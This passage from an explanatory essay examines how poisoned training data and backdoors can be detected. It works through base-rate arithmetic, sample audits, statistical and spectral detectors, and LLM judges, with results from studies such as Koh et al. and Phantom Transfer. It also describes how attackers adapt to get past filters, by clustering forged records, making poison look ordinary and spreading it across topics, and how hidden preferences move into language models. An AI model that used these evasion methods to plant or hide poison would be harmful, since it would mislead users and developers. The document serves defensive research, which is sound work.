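Axelsson also compared the published results of several detectors. Those that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to what he required, but in the largest evaluation such systems' detection rates fell sharply for new attacks. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more events without attracting proportionately more intruders. Training data has the same problem if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant while the corpus grows. In the example corpus, poison is already about 20 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions.

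Developers can easily overlook this when they test a detector on a data set with plenty of poison. In a test set that is half poisoned, the detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the same effect in financial data, where official records show which flags are correct. They ran a detector for the price jumps that follow economic announcements on three sets of candidate dates. Its precision was 100% when every date had an announcement, 91% when 82% of the dates had one, and 18.3% when about 10% did. Someone who had averaged the first two figures would have expected a precision of 95.5% in the third set.

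A small test set also cannot show whether a false-positive rate is low enough. If a detector flags none of 10,000 clean documents, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. To confirm a rate of one in a million, a developer would need about three million documents known to be clean, and nobody has such a collection of scraped web pages.

### Reading a random sample

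Auditors could instead read documents chosen at random. The probability that a sample of k documents contains no poison is about (1 − π)ᵏ. For this to fall to 5%, k has to be about 3.1 million, or 1.2% of the corpus. If a reader takes three minutes per document (750 words at 250 words a minute, again an assumption), the audit takes about 155,000 hours. That is 86 years of work for one person, or most of a year for a team of 100, and the sample would probably contain about three poisoned documents. The readers would also have to recognise them, which is easy if the poison is gibberish but not if it is a plausible false dose.

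If auditors read 10,000 documents in a smaller audit and find no poison, they can conclude only that the corpus contains no more than about 78,000 poisoned documents, which is over 300 times as many as the attacker needs.

The imprecise detector is useful here despite its low precision, because poisoned documents are about 100 times as common among the documents it flags as in the whole corpus. Reading 31,500 randomly chosen flagged documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned, and one person could do that in less than a year. Reading all 2.6 million to find nearly all the poison would take that person 72 years.

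The auditors' workload grows with the corpus if the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, but not if the attacker needs a fixed percentage. If 0.1% of the documents are poisoned, a sample of about 3,000 is enough in a corpus of any size. If 250 documents are poisoned, auditors have to read 1.2% of the corpus whatever its size, so a corpus ten times as large takes ten times as long. Small data sets take much less time to check. The hospital, with 20 poisoned records among 10,000, would need to read about 1,400 records, which would take roughly 70 hours at the same speed.

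### Averages over the whole corpus

Software can scan every document, and it may not need to classify each one correctly to detect poisoning. Suppose it scores each document on something like how unusual its wording is, and poisoned documents score slightly higher on average. Each poisoned document may look unremarkable, but together they raise the average for the corpus, and that shift may be detectable, just as many throws can reveal a slightly loaded die.

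Let d be the difference between the average scores of poisoned and clean documents, measured in standard deviations of the clean scores. With m poisoned documents among n, the total score rises by m × d. The total also varies by chance, by about √n if the scores are independent. The strength of the signal, in standard errors, is therefore:

signal = m × d / √n

If the poison rate ε is fixed, m equals εn and the formula becomes εd√n, so the signal grows with the corpus instead of shrinking.

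| Documents in the data set | Signal from 250 poisoned documents (d = 1) | Signal from a poison rate of 0.1% (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.025 | 10 |
| 260 million | 0.016 | 16 |

A larger data set therefore makes poisoning easier to detect when the attack needs a fixed share of the data, but harder when a fixed number of documents is enough. In the example corpus, an attacker could plant about 32,000 documents with d = 1 before the signal reached the usual threshold of 2.

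The growing signal in the last column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the defender knows the average score of clean text exactly. A poison rate of 0.1% with d = 1 raises the average by only a thousandth of a standard deviation. Two clean crawls a month apart could easily differ by more than that, and collecting more documents would not remove the difference. A similar requirement arises in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026), which tests whether a developer trained a model on a given collection of texts. The test compares the collection with texts from the same underlying distribution that are known not to have been in the training data. A test for poison would need clean documents that match the corpus just as closely.

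Dividing the corpus into topics can restore the signal if the poison is concentrated. Suppose all 250 documents concern one topic with 10,000 documents. The signal within that topic is 2.5, but the corpus has 26,000 topics of that size, and about 160 clean ones would reach 2.5 by chance. If the topic has only 2,500 documents, the signal is 5, and fewer than one in ten searches through all 104,000 topics would produce that value by chance. A defender therefore has a reasonable prospect of detecting false claims about one rare disease, provided the topics are narrow enough and the poison differs measurably from other text on the subject. An attacker who plants a trigger can avoid such detection by spreading the documents over many subjects.

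### Detectable but not identifiable

An average gives every document equal weight, although most of the evidence may lie among the highest scores. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) studied how much better a test can do by concentrating on those scores. They were interested in other problems, such as detecting a biological attack when only a few districts report slightly more illness than usual, but the same mathematics applies to finding poisoned documents.

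In their model, clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small fraction of the scores, n to the power −β, follow the same curve shifted upwards by d. If β is greater than ½, fewer than √n scores are shifted, and the average cannot reveal them at the strengths the model considers. Writing the shift as d = √(2r ln n), Donoho and Jin give a detection boundary, the value that r must exceed for any test to work:

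- r > β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1

Below the boundary, even the best possible test does little better than guessing as n becomes very large. Above it, a test can show that some scores are shifted, but identifying which ones requires a larger shift. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, distinguish the region where the shifted scores are only detectable from the region where they are also identifiable. The second region begins at r = β, or d = √(2 ln(n/m)).

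For the example corpus, √n is about 16,000, far more than 250, and β is 0.715. The two thresholds are then:

| Documents, of which 250 are poisoned | d needed to detect that poison is present | d needed to identify most poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 260 million | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 15 billion | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Both thresholds rise slowly. Going from 260 million documents to 15 billion, or 15 trillion tokens, makes the average almost eight times less sensitive but raises the requirement for identification only from 5.3 to 6.0. A larger data set therefore does little to hide poison that looks very unusual, but poison that looks nearly normal soon becomes undetectable by that score.

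Donoho and Jin developed a test for the region in between, based on an idea that the statistician John Tukey called higher criticism. In Tukey's story, a young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance thresholds and looks for the greatest excess over chance. Donoho and Jin proved that it works wherever the best possible test does, and it doesn't require knowing in advance how many scores are shifted or by how much.

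If the scores from the detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate follow two bell curves of equal width, poisoned documents in the example corpus score on average 4.65 standard deviations higher than clean ones, which puts them in the middle region. About 75 clean documents should score more than 5 standard deviations above the clean average by chance. About 91 poisoned documents should too, which brings the total to 166, far more than chance could explain. The detector's precision is therefore about 55% at this strict threshold, compared with 0.01% at the original one, and a person could read all 166 documents in a day. But the other 159 poisoned documents score lower, among many more clean ones. To catch 90% of the poison, the defender would also have to flag about 97,000 clean documents.

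Real detectors are unlikely to do this well. The calculation assumes that only one clean document in 3.5 million scores above 5, but web text includes price lists, computer code, machine translations and other unusual text that could score high. If one clean document in 10,000 scored above 5, the 91 poisoned documents would be mixed in with 26,000 clean ones. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the detection boundary well beyond bell curves, but a defender would still need to know how clean scores behave at the extremes. The boundary also describes what happens as n grows without limit. At d = 3, just above the threshold of 2.9, the excess in the example corpus is less than one standard error at every cut-off, so 260 million documents are too few for the theory to help.

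The boundary applies to one particular score. An attack that is invisible by one measure may be obvious by another, so the boundary does not mean that poison is undetectable in general. It describes how strongly a measurable feature must separate poisoned documents from clean ones, and the defender still has to find such a feature.

### Discarding one percent of the corpus

A developer who wants a clean training set can discard all 2.6 million flagged documents without finding out which are poisoned. This is the best reply to the base-rate argument, which assumes that someone must investigate every alarm. Although 99.99% of the discarded documents would be harmless, the developer would still have more than 257 million left. Only two or three of those would be poisoned, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

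Losing another 1% of their data would hardly matter to most developers, who already discard far more. The curation steps that Graf and colleagues tested removed more than nine in ten of the pages with comments. Filters with a narrower purpose removed between 0.94% and 8.42% of the pretraining documents for the language models described in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of content filtering.

The attacker can respond by planting more. If a filter has recall R, the attacker has to place m / (1 − R) documents for m to survive:

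| Filter's recall | Documents the attacker must place for 250 to survive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

The last few percentage points of recall add the most to the attacker's work. Raising recall from 0% to 50% doubles that work, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. For web comments, a filter with 99% recall would increase Graf and colleagues' estimate from about 190,000 pages to 19 million, and the number of comments from about 6,400 to 640,000.

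A filter with 99% recall would also restrict other routes of attack. If the example corpus had the same share of Wikipedia articles as Dolma 3, it would contain about 174,000 of them. The estimate by Carlini's team implies that an attacker could alter about 11,000 of these just before a snapshot. About 1,100 would survive a filter with 90% recall, which is more than enough for the attack, but only about 110 would survive one with 99%.

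Planting 25,000 documents would also make the attack easier to notice. The number of flagged documents would rise by nearly 25,000, while chance makes it vary by only about 1,600. But that rise is still less than 1%, so the developer would have to know the normal number very precisely to detect it.

### When the poison looks ordinary

All of this depends on the filter's recall, and the attacker can influence that by writing documents that resemble clean ones. If scores follow bell curves, the effect is easy to calculate:

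| Average difference from clean documents (d) | Recall when the filter discards 1% of clean documents | Documents the attacker must place | Clean documents the filter must discard for 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65 | 99% | 25,000 | 1% |
| 4 | 95% | 5,300 | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 1,000 | 25% |
| 2 | 37% | 400 | 63% |
| 1 | 9% | 275 | 91% |

At d = 1, the attacker needs 25 extra documents to offset the filter, and the developer would have to discard most of the corpus to restore 99% recall. Making the poison look ordinary may not weaken the attack, since plain prose produced the stronger backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

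Measurements on real data suggest that the bottom of the table is realistic. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers deliberately faulty code. Of the samples, 66.5% contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a publicly available curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real source code. As a poison detector, that pipeline would have a recall of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so an attacker would need to place 267 documents for 250 to get through. The pipeline does not check whether code is correct, so this is not a fair test of purpose-built detectors.

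Purpose-built filters have also failed on poison that resembles ordinary records. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters including three anomaly detectors and an LLM judge, and most configurations found none of the poison. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise poisoned code that still works, but the settings that raised its recall also made it flag all the clean code.

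### What the filter removes by mistake

A false-positive rate of 1% may be optimistic. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data sets of images and captions, removed 5–10% of the examples from clean collections and 20% from a clean mixture of several. Its rules did not reliably leave clean data sets intact, and most data sets may well be clean.

Losing clean documents matters more when a developer has little data to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied pretraining with limited data and concluded that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. Models even benefited from documents whose words were in random order. The experiments tested junk, though, so they don't show that poison is harmless, and the paper acknowledges that false content written like high-quality text could do damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds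 that a filter which removes whole documents loses a lot of harmless text when the unwanted part is short. For example, to remove a planted 38-word comment, such a filter must also delete the article above it.

The filter's mistakes are also unlikely to be evenly distributed. A filter that looks for unusual text will tend to remove documents on rare diseases, minority languages and obscure technical subjects, so one that removes 1% of genuine documents overall may remove half of them in some fields. Suppose the corpus has 2,000 genuine documents about a rare drug interaction, and an attacker adds 250 false ones in ordinary medical prose. If the filter removes half of the genuine documents because of their unusual vocabulary but misses the false ones, the share of documents on this subject that are false rises from 11% to 20%. This strengthens the attack if wrong advice depends on the share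 of poisoned records about the same cases.

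## Statistical detectors and the attacks adapted to them

Statistical detectors look for poisoned records using only the numbers that describe each record, without assessing what the record means. The simplest remove the records furthest from the rest, on the assumption that poisoned records are unusual.

### Removing the most unusual records

In the invented hospital, 100 forged records of 15 mg among 10,000 real ones raised the recommended dose for a subgroup of 400 patients from 10 to 11 mg. If the hospital discards the 5% of records with doses furthest from the overall average, the cut-off is about 4 mg from that average. The filter then removes all the forged records, along with about 400 genuine ones, and the attack fails.

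An attacker who knows about the filter can instead forge records with doses of 13.5 mg. These pass, and 160 of them raise the subgroup's dose to 11 mg again. The filter makes the attacker forge 60% more records but does not stop the attack.

Filtering each subgroup separately can make the effect of the poisoning worse. The original 100 forged records raise the subgroup's average to 11 mg, and the filter measures distance from that average. A forged dose of 15 mg is then 4 mg away, while a genuine dose of 6.5 mg is 4.5 mg away. The filter removes 25 of the 500 records, and typically all 25 would be genuine, most of them low doses. Their removal would raise the recommended dose further, to about 11.2 mg.

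Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied how much damage an attacker can do by adapting to filters of this kind. They tested five, which remove:

- records far from the average of their class
- records far from that average along the line between the two classes' averages
- records that a model trained on all the data fits badly
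- records that do not follow the data's main patterns of variation
- records far from their nearest neighbours

The defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3%. None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past the filters, but those attacks had not been designed with filters in mind. The new attacks got past them in two ways. Some filters compare a record with a few others near it, so forged records placed close together make each other look normal. Other filters use averages that 3% of poison hardly changes, so the attacker can calculate in advance which records will pass and search among them for the most harmful.

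| Data set | Task | Training examples | Test error, clean | Test error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Recognising spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | Telling good film reviews from bad | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | Telling dogs from fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Telling the digits 1 and 7 apart | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

The last column shows the error under the filter that protected the model best. The filters failed on the two text collections but limited the damage on the images. Earlier work had proved that the two filters based on class averages prevent any attack at these poison rates from greatly increasing the error on those image sets. A filter can therefore limit the damage from poison it fails to detect. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more dimensions and less clearly separated classes. The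 film reviews, for example, have 89,527 features for only 25,000 examples.

The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the attacks aimed to increase overall error rather than change selected decisions. The poisoned texts existed only as word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical message, so a human reader could have noticed something the filters missed.

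### Spectral signatures

A trained neural network offers another place to look. As it processes an image, its later layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called a representation, that captures what matters for the classification. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images which look ordinary can be outliers in this form. Their method has six steps:

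1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all images with the same label and record the representation rᵢ of each.
3. Subtract the average representation r̄ from each.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², which is large if the image is far from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

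The method works because training makes the poisoned images stand out in the network's representation. If an attacker adds aeroplanes with an odd pixel and labels them as birds, the pixel is the only sign that these images belong with the birds. The network therefore learns to give the pixel great weight, which moves the poisoned aeroplanes away from the real birds. In the images themselves, the signal was too weak for the method to detect.

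They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 small training images for each of ten labels. In the eight main attacks with 250 poisoned images, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. The detector removed all the poisoned images in four of these attacks and missed 57 in the worst case. Even in that case, the attack success rate after retraining was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

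The method achieved this high recall by discarding many clean images. Because the defender doesn't know which label is affected, it removes images from every label, taking from each one and a half times as many as the defender thinks an attacker might have added. With an assumed maximum of 250, it would remove 3,750 images across the ten labels. At least 3,500 of these would be clean, a false-positive rate of 7%, and at best one removed image in 15 would be poisoned. The networks' accuracy did not suffer, but this precision would be far too low to prove that an attack had occurred.

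#### When the method must work

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is guaranteed to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with one label, Δ the distance between the average representations of clean and poisoned images, and σ an upper limit on the standard deviation within either group in any direction. If ε is below one half and

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off along v separates the groups almost completely. Fewer than a share ε of the clean images are beyond it, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it.

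The division by ε comes from step 4. Poisoned images add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is small compared with the natural variance, the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. Rarer poison must therefore be more unusual:

| Poisoned share of the label | Distance that guarantees success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 standard deviations |
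| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 77 |
| One in a million | 2,400 |

The method can succeed at smaller distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the best constant. But the table shows why success with 250 images among 5,000 is little evidence that the method would find 250 documents among 260 million. A pretraining corpus also has no labels for grouping its documents, and the developer would have to pay for a full training run before the filter could start. The method is easier to use for fine-tuning, where data sets are smaller. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code, and reports that attacks on them reached a 100% success rate with only 1% of the data poisoned.

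An attacker can also keep Δ small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that, unlike those in earlier attacks, are correctly labelled and show no visible trigger. The researchers identified the poisoned class for the detector. Of that class's 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the detector could flag 135. In most tests it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best one it found almost half. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17, so in most tests the detector did worse than chance. The poisoned images were apparently close to the average, and the method flags only the images farthest from it.

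### Clusters and rescaled directions

Activation clustering uses the same kind of representation but looks for a separate group instead of extreme values. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the observation that a poisoned network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a real bird as a bird because of the bird's features, but labels a poisoned aeroplane as a bird because of the trigger together with the aeroplane's features. The method takes the last hidden layer's output for all images with one label, reduces it to fewer dimensions and divides the images into two clusters.

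*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even if nothing is poisoned. The defender still has to decide whether the division indicates poisoning, for example by measuring how clearly the clusters are separated. Clean data may also contain two natural groups, such as perched and flying birds. If the trigger is subtle, the poisoned images may not form a cluster of their own.

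SPECTRE, a method from 2021, addresses a weakness of spectral signatures, which can fail when the greatest variation in a class is natural. Suppose the backgrounds of the bird pictures vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, and everything else varies with a standard deviation of 1. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class and differ from the clean ones by 6 along another direction. They raise the variance along that direction from 1 to 2.7, but the variance of the backgrounds is 100. The spectral method would therefore choose the direction of the backgrounds and discard pictures of birds in unusual settings.

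SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The backgrounds then have a variance of 1, while the direction with the poison has a variance of 2.7. But the defender has to estimate the clean variation from data that contains poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that an ordinary estimate fails because it includes the variance added by the poison, so whitening reduces every direction to 1 and erases the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of extreme records can hardly influence.

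This improvement did not make detection reliable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on poisoned training sets that an algorithm had compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE worked in some cases, including one based on photographs of house numbers, but could not tell poisoned images from clean ones in sets derived from CIFAR-10.

### Why a backdoor can look like a genuine feature

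Better statistics alone may not be enough to detect backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

Researchers made a backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and leaving the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other pictures containing a hat as cats. Each poisoned record was a plausible picture of a cat with the correct label. An unpoisoned collection could also contain many cats in hats, and a model trained on it might learn the same rule.

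Some features work as triggers even though nobody planted them. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model classify the picture as a tennis ball, and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found many such natural backdoors and tested activation clustering on them. The scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored as more suspicious than sets with the trigger.

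The same ambiguity arises in the hospital. Suppose 100 referral letters contain the phrase "on dialysis" and those patients receive half the usual dose, while another 100 contain an odd phrase and those patients receive double. Statistically, both phrases are rare and strongly affect the dose. A pharmacist can recognise that only the dialysis patients' dose change has a medical reason, but this knowledge is not in the data.

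#### Assumptions that make detection possible

Every detector therefore depends on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Khaddaj and colleagues identify several, and Koh and colleagues describe others that require additional information:

| Assumption | What the detector can look for | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records have different representations | Outliers or separate clusters | The attacker designs poison to avoid the difference |
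| The trigger has a simple form, such as a small patch | Patterns of that form | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records do not help the model with clean ones | Records that conflict with the rest | The poisoned records have correct labels |
| Poison arrives within a short period | Sudden changes over time | The attacker spreads it over a long period |
| Some of the data is known to be clean | Records that differ from it or change a model trained on it | The trusted data is too narrow, or the attacker can alter it |

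Trusted data comes closest to supplying the information that statistical detectors lack. If a hospital has an older archive in which the odd phrase never affected the dose, the new pattern becomes suspicious. But a new drug or guideline would also produce patterns absent from the archive. A developer with a large trusted set could train on that alone, but Koh and colleagues call it an open question whether a small one can stop attacks without making the defender reject unfamiliar clean records.

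Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output. If g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on k others that have it, the strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k). A successful backdoor must raise the output from a low value with no poisoned records to a high one with all p of them, so its strength must be large at some point in between. A natural feature that was even stronger would make a more effective trigger than the planted one.

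To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 and measured how each image affected predictions for the others. They then removed the 10% of images most closely associated with the strongest feature (20% in one experiment). The following table compares the resulting accuracy on images with the trigger. Accuracy on images without it was about 86%. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set.

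| Poisoned images | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 13% | 13% | not given | 14% | 83% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 81% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 85% |

The older detectors look much weaker here than in the experiments of Tran and colleagues, partly because more of the data was poisoned. At a rate of 5%, the 2,500 mislabelled images would make up about a third of the images with the attacker's label, so they were not a small group of outliers. The researchers also wrote their own version of the spectral method, and they were comparing existing detectors with one they had invented. Inverse self-paced learning, an existing detector that also judges records by their effect on training, did about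 as well as theirs in most of the eight experiments.

The assumption about strength has limits too. One attack added so much poison that the model learned the whole backdoor from half of the data. Further examples changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero until the researchers trained on smaller samples. Their example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, which a model learns quickly from a few pictures. In a data set without any attack, the method would therefore tend to discard rare but valuable cases. It is less suited to a small bias, such as the extra 1 mg in the hospital, than to a backdoor that reverses the model's answer. It is also impractical for large language models, because nobody could train 100,000 copies of one.

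### A 2026 test on language models

The results up to 2023 all come from small classifiers, mostly for images. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested the same detectors on fine-tuning data for language models. They instructed one model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that referred to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to prefer it. The effect varied widely. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers to questions about its favourites, but Gemma-4-12B did so in only 6%. Models trained on clean answers never named him.

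The attack survived all 11 data-level defences in the study. These included activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, a general outlier detector that the researchers tried on some of the attacks.

This is the most recent evidence against such detectors, but the test was harder than the one they were designed for. Draganov and colleagues took the representations from a general-purpose model for comparing sentences, not from a model trained on the poisoned data. The spectral method had worked on images because the poisoned network itself amplified the trigger, and there is no reason to expect this of a model that was never trained on the poison. Most of the data sets in the study also contained only poisoned answers. If the outlier detectors were run on such data, there was no clean majority to compare the poison with. An outside attacker could rarely supply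 an entire data set, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number.

### Who has the last move

Most studies assume that the attacker knows the detector. Koh and colleagues justify this on the principle that a defence should work even against a well-informed attacker. The assumption is realistic for published detectors and open pipelines, because an attacker can download the filters and discard any text that fails. Even if a filter is secret, an attacker can learn about it from what it rejects. For example, a contractor who supplies a hospital with training records learns something about the hospital's filter each time a batch is rejected.

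Someone who plants pages on the web has much less information and does not know which developers will collect the pages, which filters they will use or what other data will determine the cut-offs. Koh and colleagues simulated part of this uncertainty by designing attacks for one training procedure and testing them on another. The attacks still worked against four of the five filters, but the fifth, which removes badly fitted records, greatly reduced the damage. An attacker who does not know the filters must also make the poison milder. In the hospital, an attacker unsure of the cut-off might forge doses of 12.5 mg instead of 13.5 mg, and would then need 267 records instead of 160.

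The attacker also gets little feedback. Months may pass between planting a page and the release of a model trained on it. If the attack fails, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter removed it or later training erased its effect. Every new attempt has to wait for another training cycle, whereas researchers who design adaptive attacks can rerun them as often as they like.

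An attacker can't change or withdraw poisoned data that others have copied. Even if the attacker deletes the original page, copies remain in crawl archives and developers' stores, where defenders can test them with detectors invented years later. If they find the poison, a developer who has kept the data and can afford to retrain the model can remove it, but can't undo the advice the model has already given.

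Nightshade, a tool artists use to spoil copied images, illustrates this with the usual roles reversed. The poisoners are protecting their own work, and the developers want to detect the poison so that they can use the images. Nightshade makes small changes to a picture's pixels so that an image generator trained on the picture associates the wrong content with a word. In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which recognises images treated with Nightshade and can largely remove the changes. Because Nightshade was public, they could treat as many clean pictures as they needed and train their detector on the results. Artists can use a better tool for new pictures, but they cannot change the copies that developers already have.

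Knowing the attack method does not always help detection this much. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of their own poison to distinguish clean answers from those written to promote each of four subjects. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Nightshade has to alter the pixels of every image it treats, but one of the poisoned answers in *Phantom Transfer* is just a correct conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

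## Using AI systems to screen data for tampering

A pharmacist can use medical knowledge to tell the dialysis patients' doses from the planted ones. Statistical detectors lack this knowledge, but large language models have learned much of it. Before training, a developer could instruct such a model to read every record and flag anything false, manipulative or out of place. This LLM judge would apply the same instructions throughout, and it could compare a claimed dose with a trusted reference work. New models also keep making this screening cheaper.

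### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a small model reads text for 10 cents per million tokens. Reading the example corpus of 260 billion tokens once would cost $26,000. Human readers spending three minutes on each document would need 13 million hours, or more than 7,000 years of work for one person. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the model would cost $1.5 million. The real cost is somewhat higher because the model also has to read its instructions with every document.

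Screening remains practical as corpora grow. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about six to train on it. Whatever the size of the corpus, a screener as large as the model being trained therefore adds about a third to the computation needed for training, and a screener a tenth of that size adds about 3%.

If the cheap model flags 1% of the documents, a developer can pay another $26,000 to have them reread by a model that costs a hundred times as much per token. The amount of text that models can read is therefore no longer the main limit on screening. Its value now depends on how much poisoned text the models detect and how much clean text they flag by mistake.

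### Poison that a judge can recognise

Draganov and colleagues tested judges on several known attacks before testing them on *Phantom Transfer*. In some tests, they gave the judge a full description of the attack, which a real defender would rarely have.

| Poisoned data | Judge's information | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with a conspicuous trigger word | No description | 100% | 6.0% |
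| Facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona | Full description | 100% | 0.07% |
| A similar attack based on Israeli dishes | Full description | 100% | 0% |
| Two codes hidden in answers to multiple-choice questions | Full description with the code | 100% | 0% |

The attack based on Israeli dishes illustrates the advantage of a judge that can interpret the meaning of text. A filter that compared word frequencies with those in clean data found none of the poison.

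Without a description, the judge had a false-positive rate of 7.8% on a clean data set, which would amount to 20 million documents in the example corpus. A description brought the rate close to zero, but the tests were too small to show that it was low enough. Each of the two coded data sets had only 1,035 clean examples, so the true rate could still be 0.3%, or about 750,000 documents in the corpus.

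### When every record looks innocent

The poison in *Phantom Transfer* consists of short, ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden preference. The answers contain no visible reference to the subject the model prefers, and AI judges found very few of them.

| Preferred subject | Recall without a description | Recall when told the method and the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 0.3% | 1.4% |
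| Ronald Reagan | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 5.8% |

Draganov and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to those on clean data. The judge without a description did even worse than this comparison suggests, since it had flagged 7.8% of the clean records. That figure is only a rough baseline for the judge given a description, and some of that judge's flags made sense. When told to look for a preference for the United Kingdom, it removed a party checklist that included "bin liners", which Americans would call trash bags. But it left at least 94% of the poisoned answers in every data set.

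The experiment made the poisoned data unusually difficult for the judge to detect, because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to filter out answers with visible references. The model rated every answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer it flagged even once. The defender's judge was therefore checking answers that the same model had already passed, and a different model might have found more.

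The attack also depends on the share of poisoned answers. Using 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 among 10,000. A contractor who supplies a complete fine-tuning set could reach such a share, as could a company whose model writes training data for others, but someone who slips a few hundred pages into a web corpus could not. A backdoor version of the attack worked even though half of its 50,000 records were clean, and neither the informed judge nor rewriting stopped it.

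Draganov and colleagues thought the answers looked harmless, but they did not formally test human reviewers. Audits of the finished models did better in one respect. Direct questioning revealed something odd in every evaluation of the plain attack, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model, but it worked much less well on backdoored models.

#### A smaller share of poison

LLM judges can also fail when poisoned records are a small minority. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones. An LLM judge assessed whether each record was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. The attack aimed to make the model reveal questions that other people had contributed, so it does not directly concern decision support.

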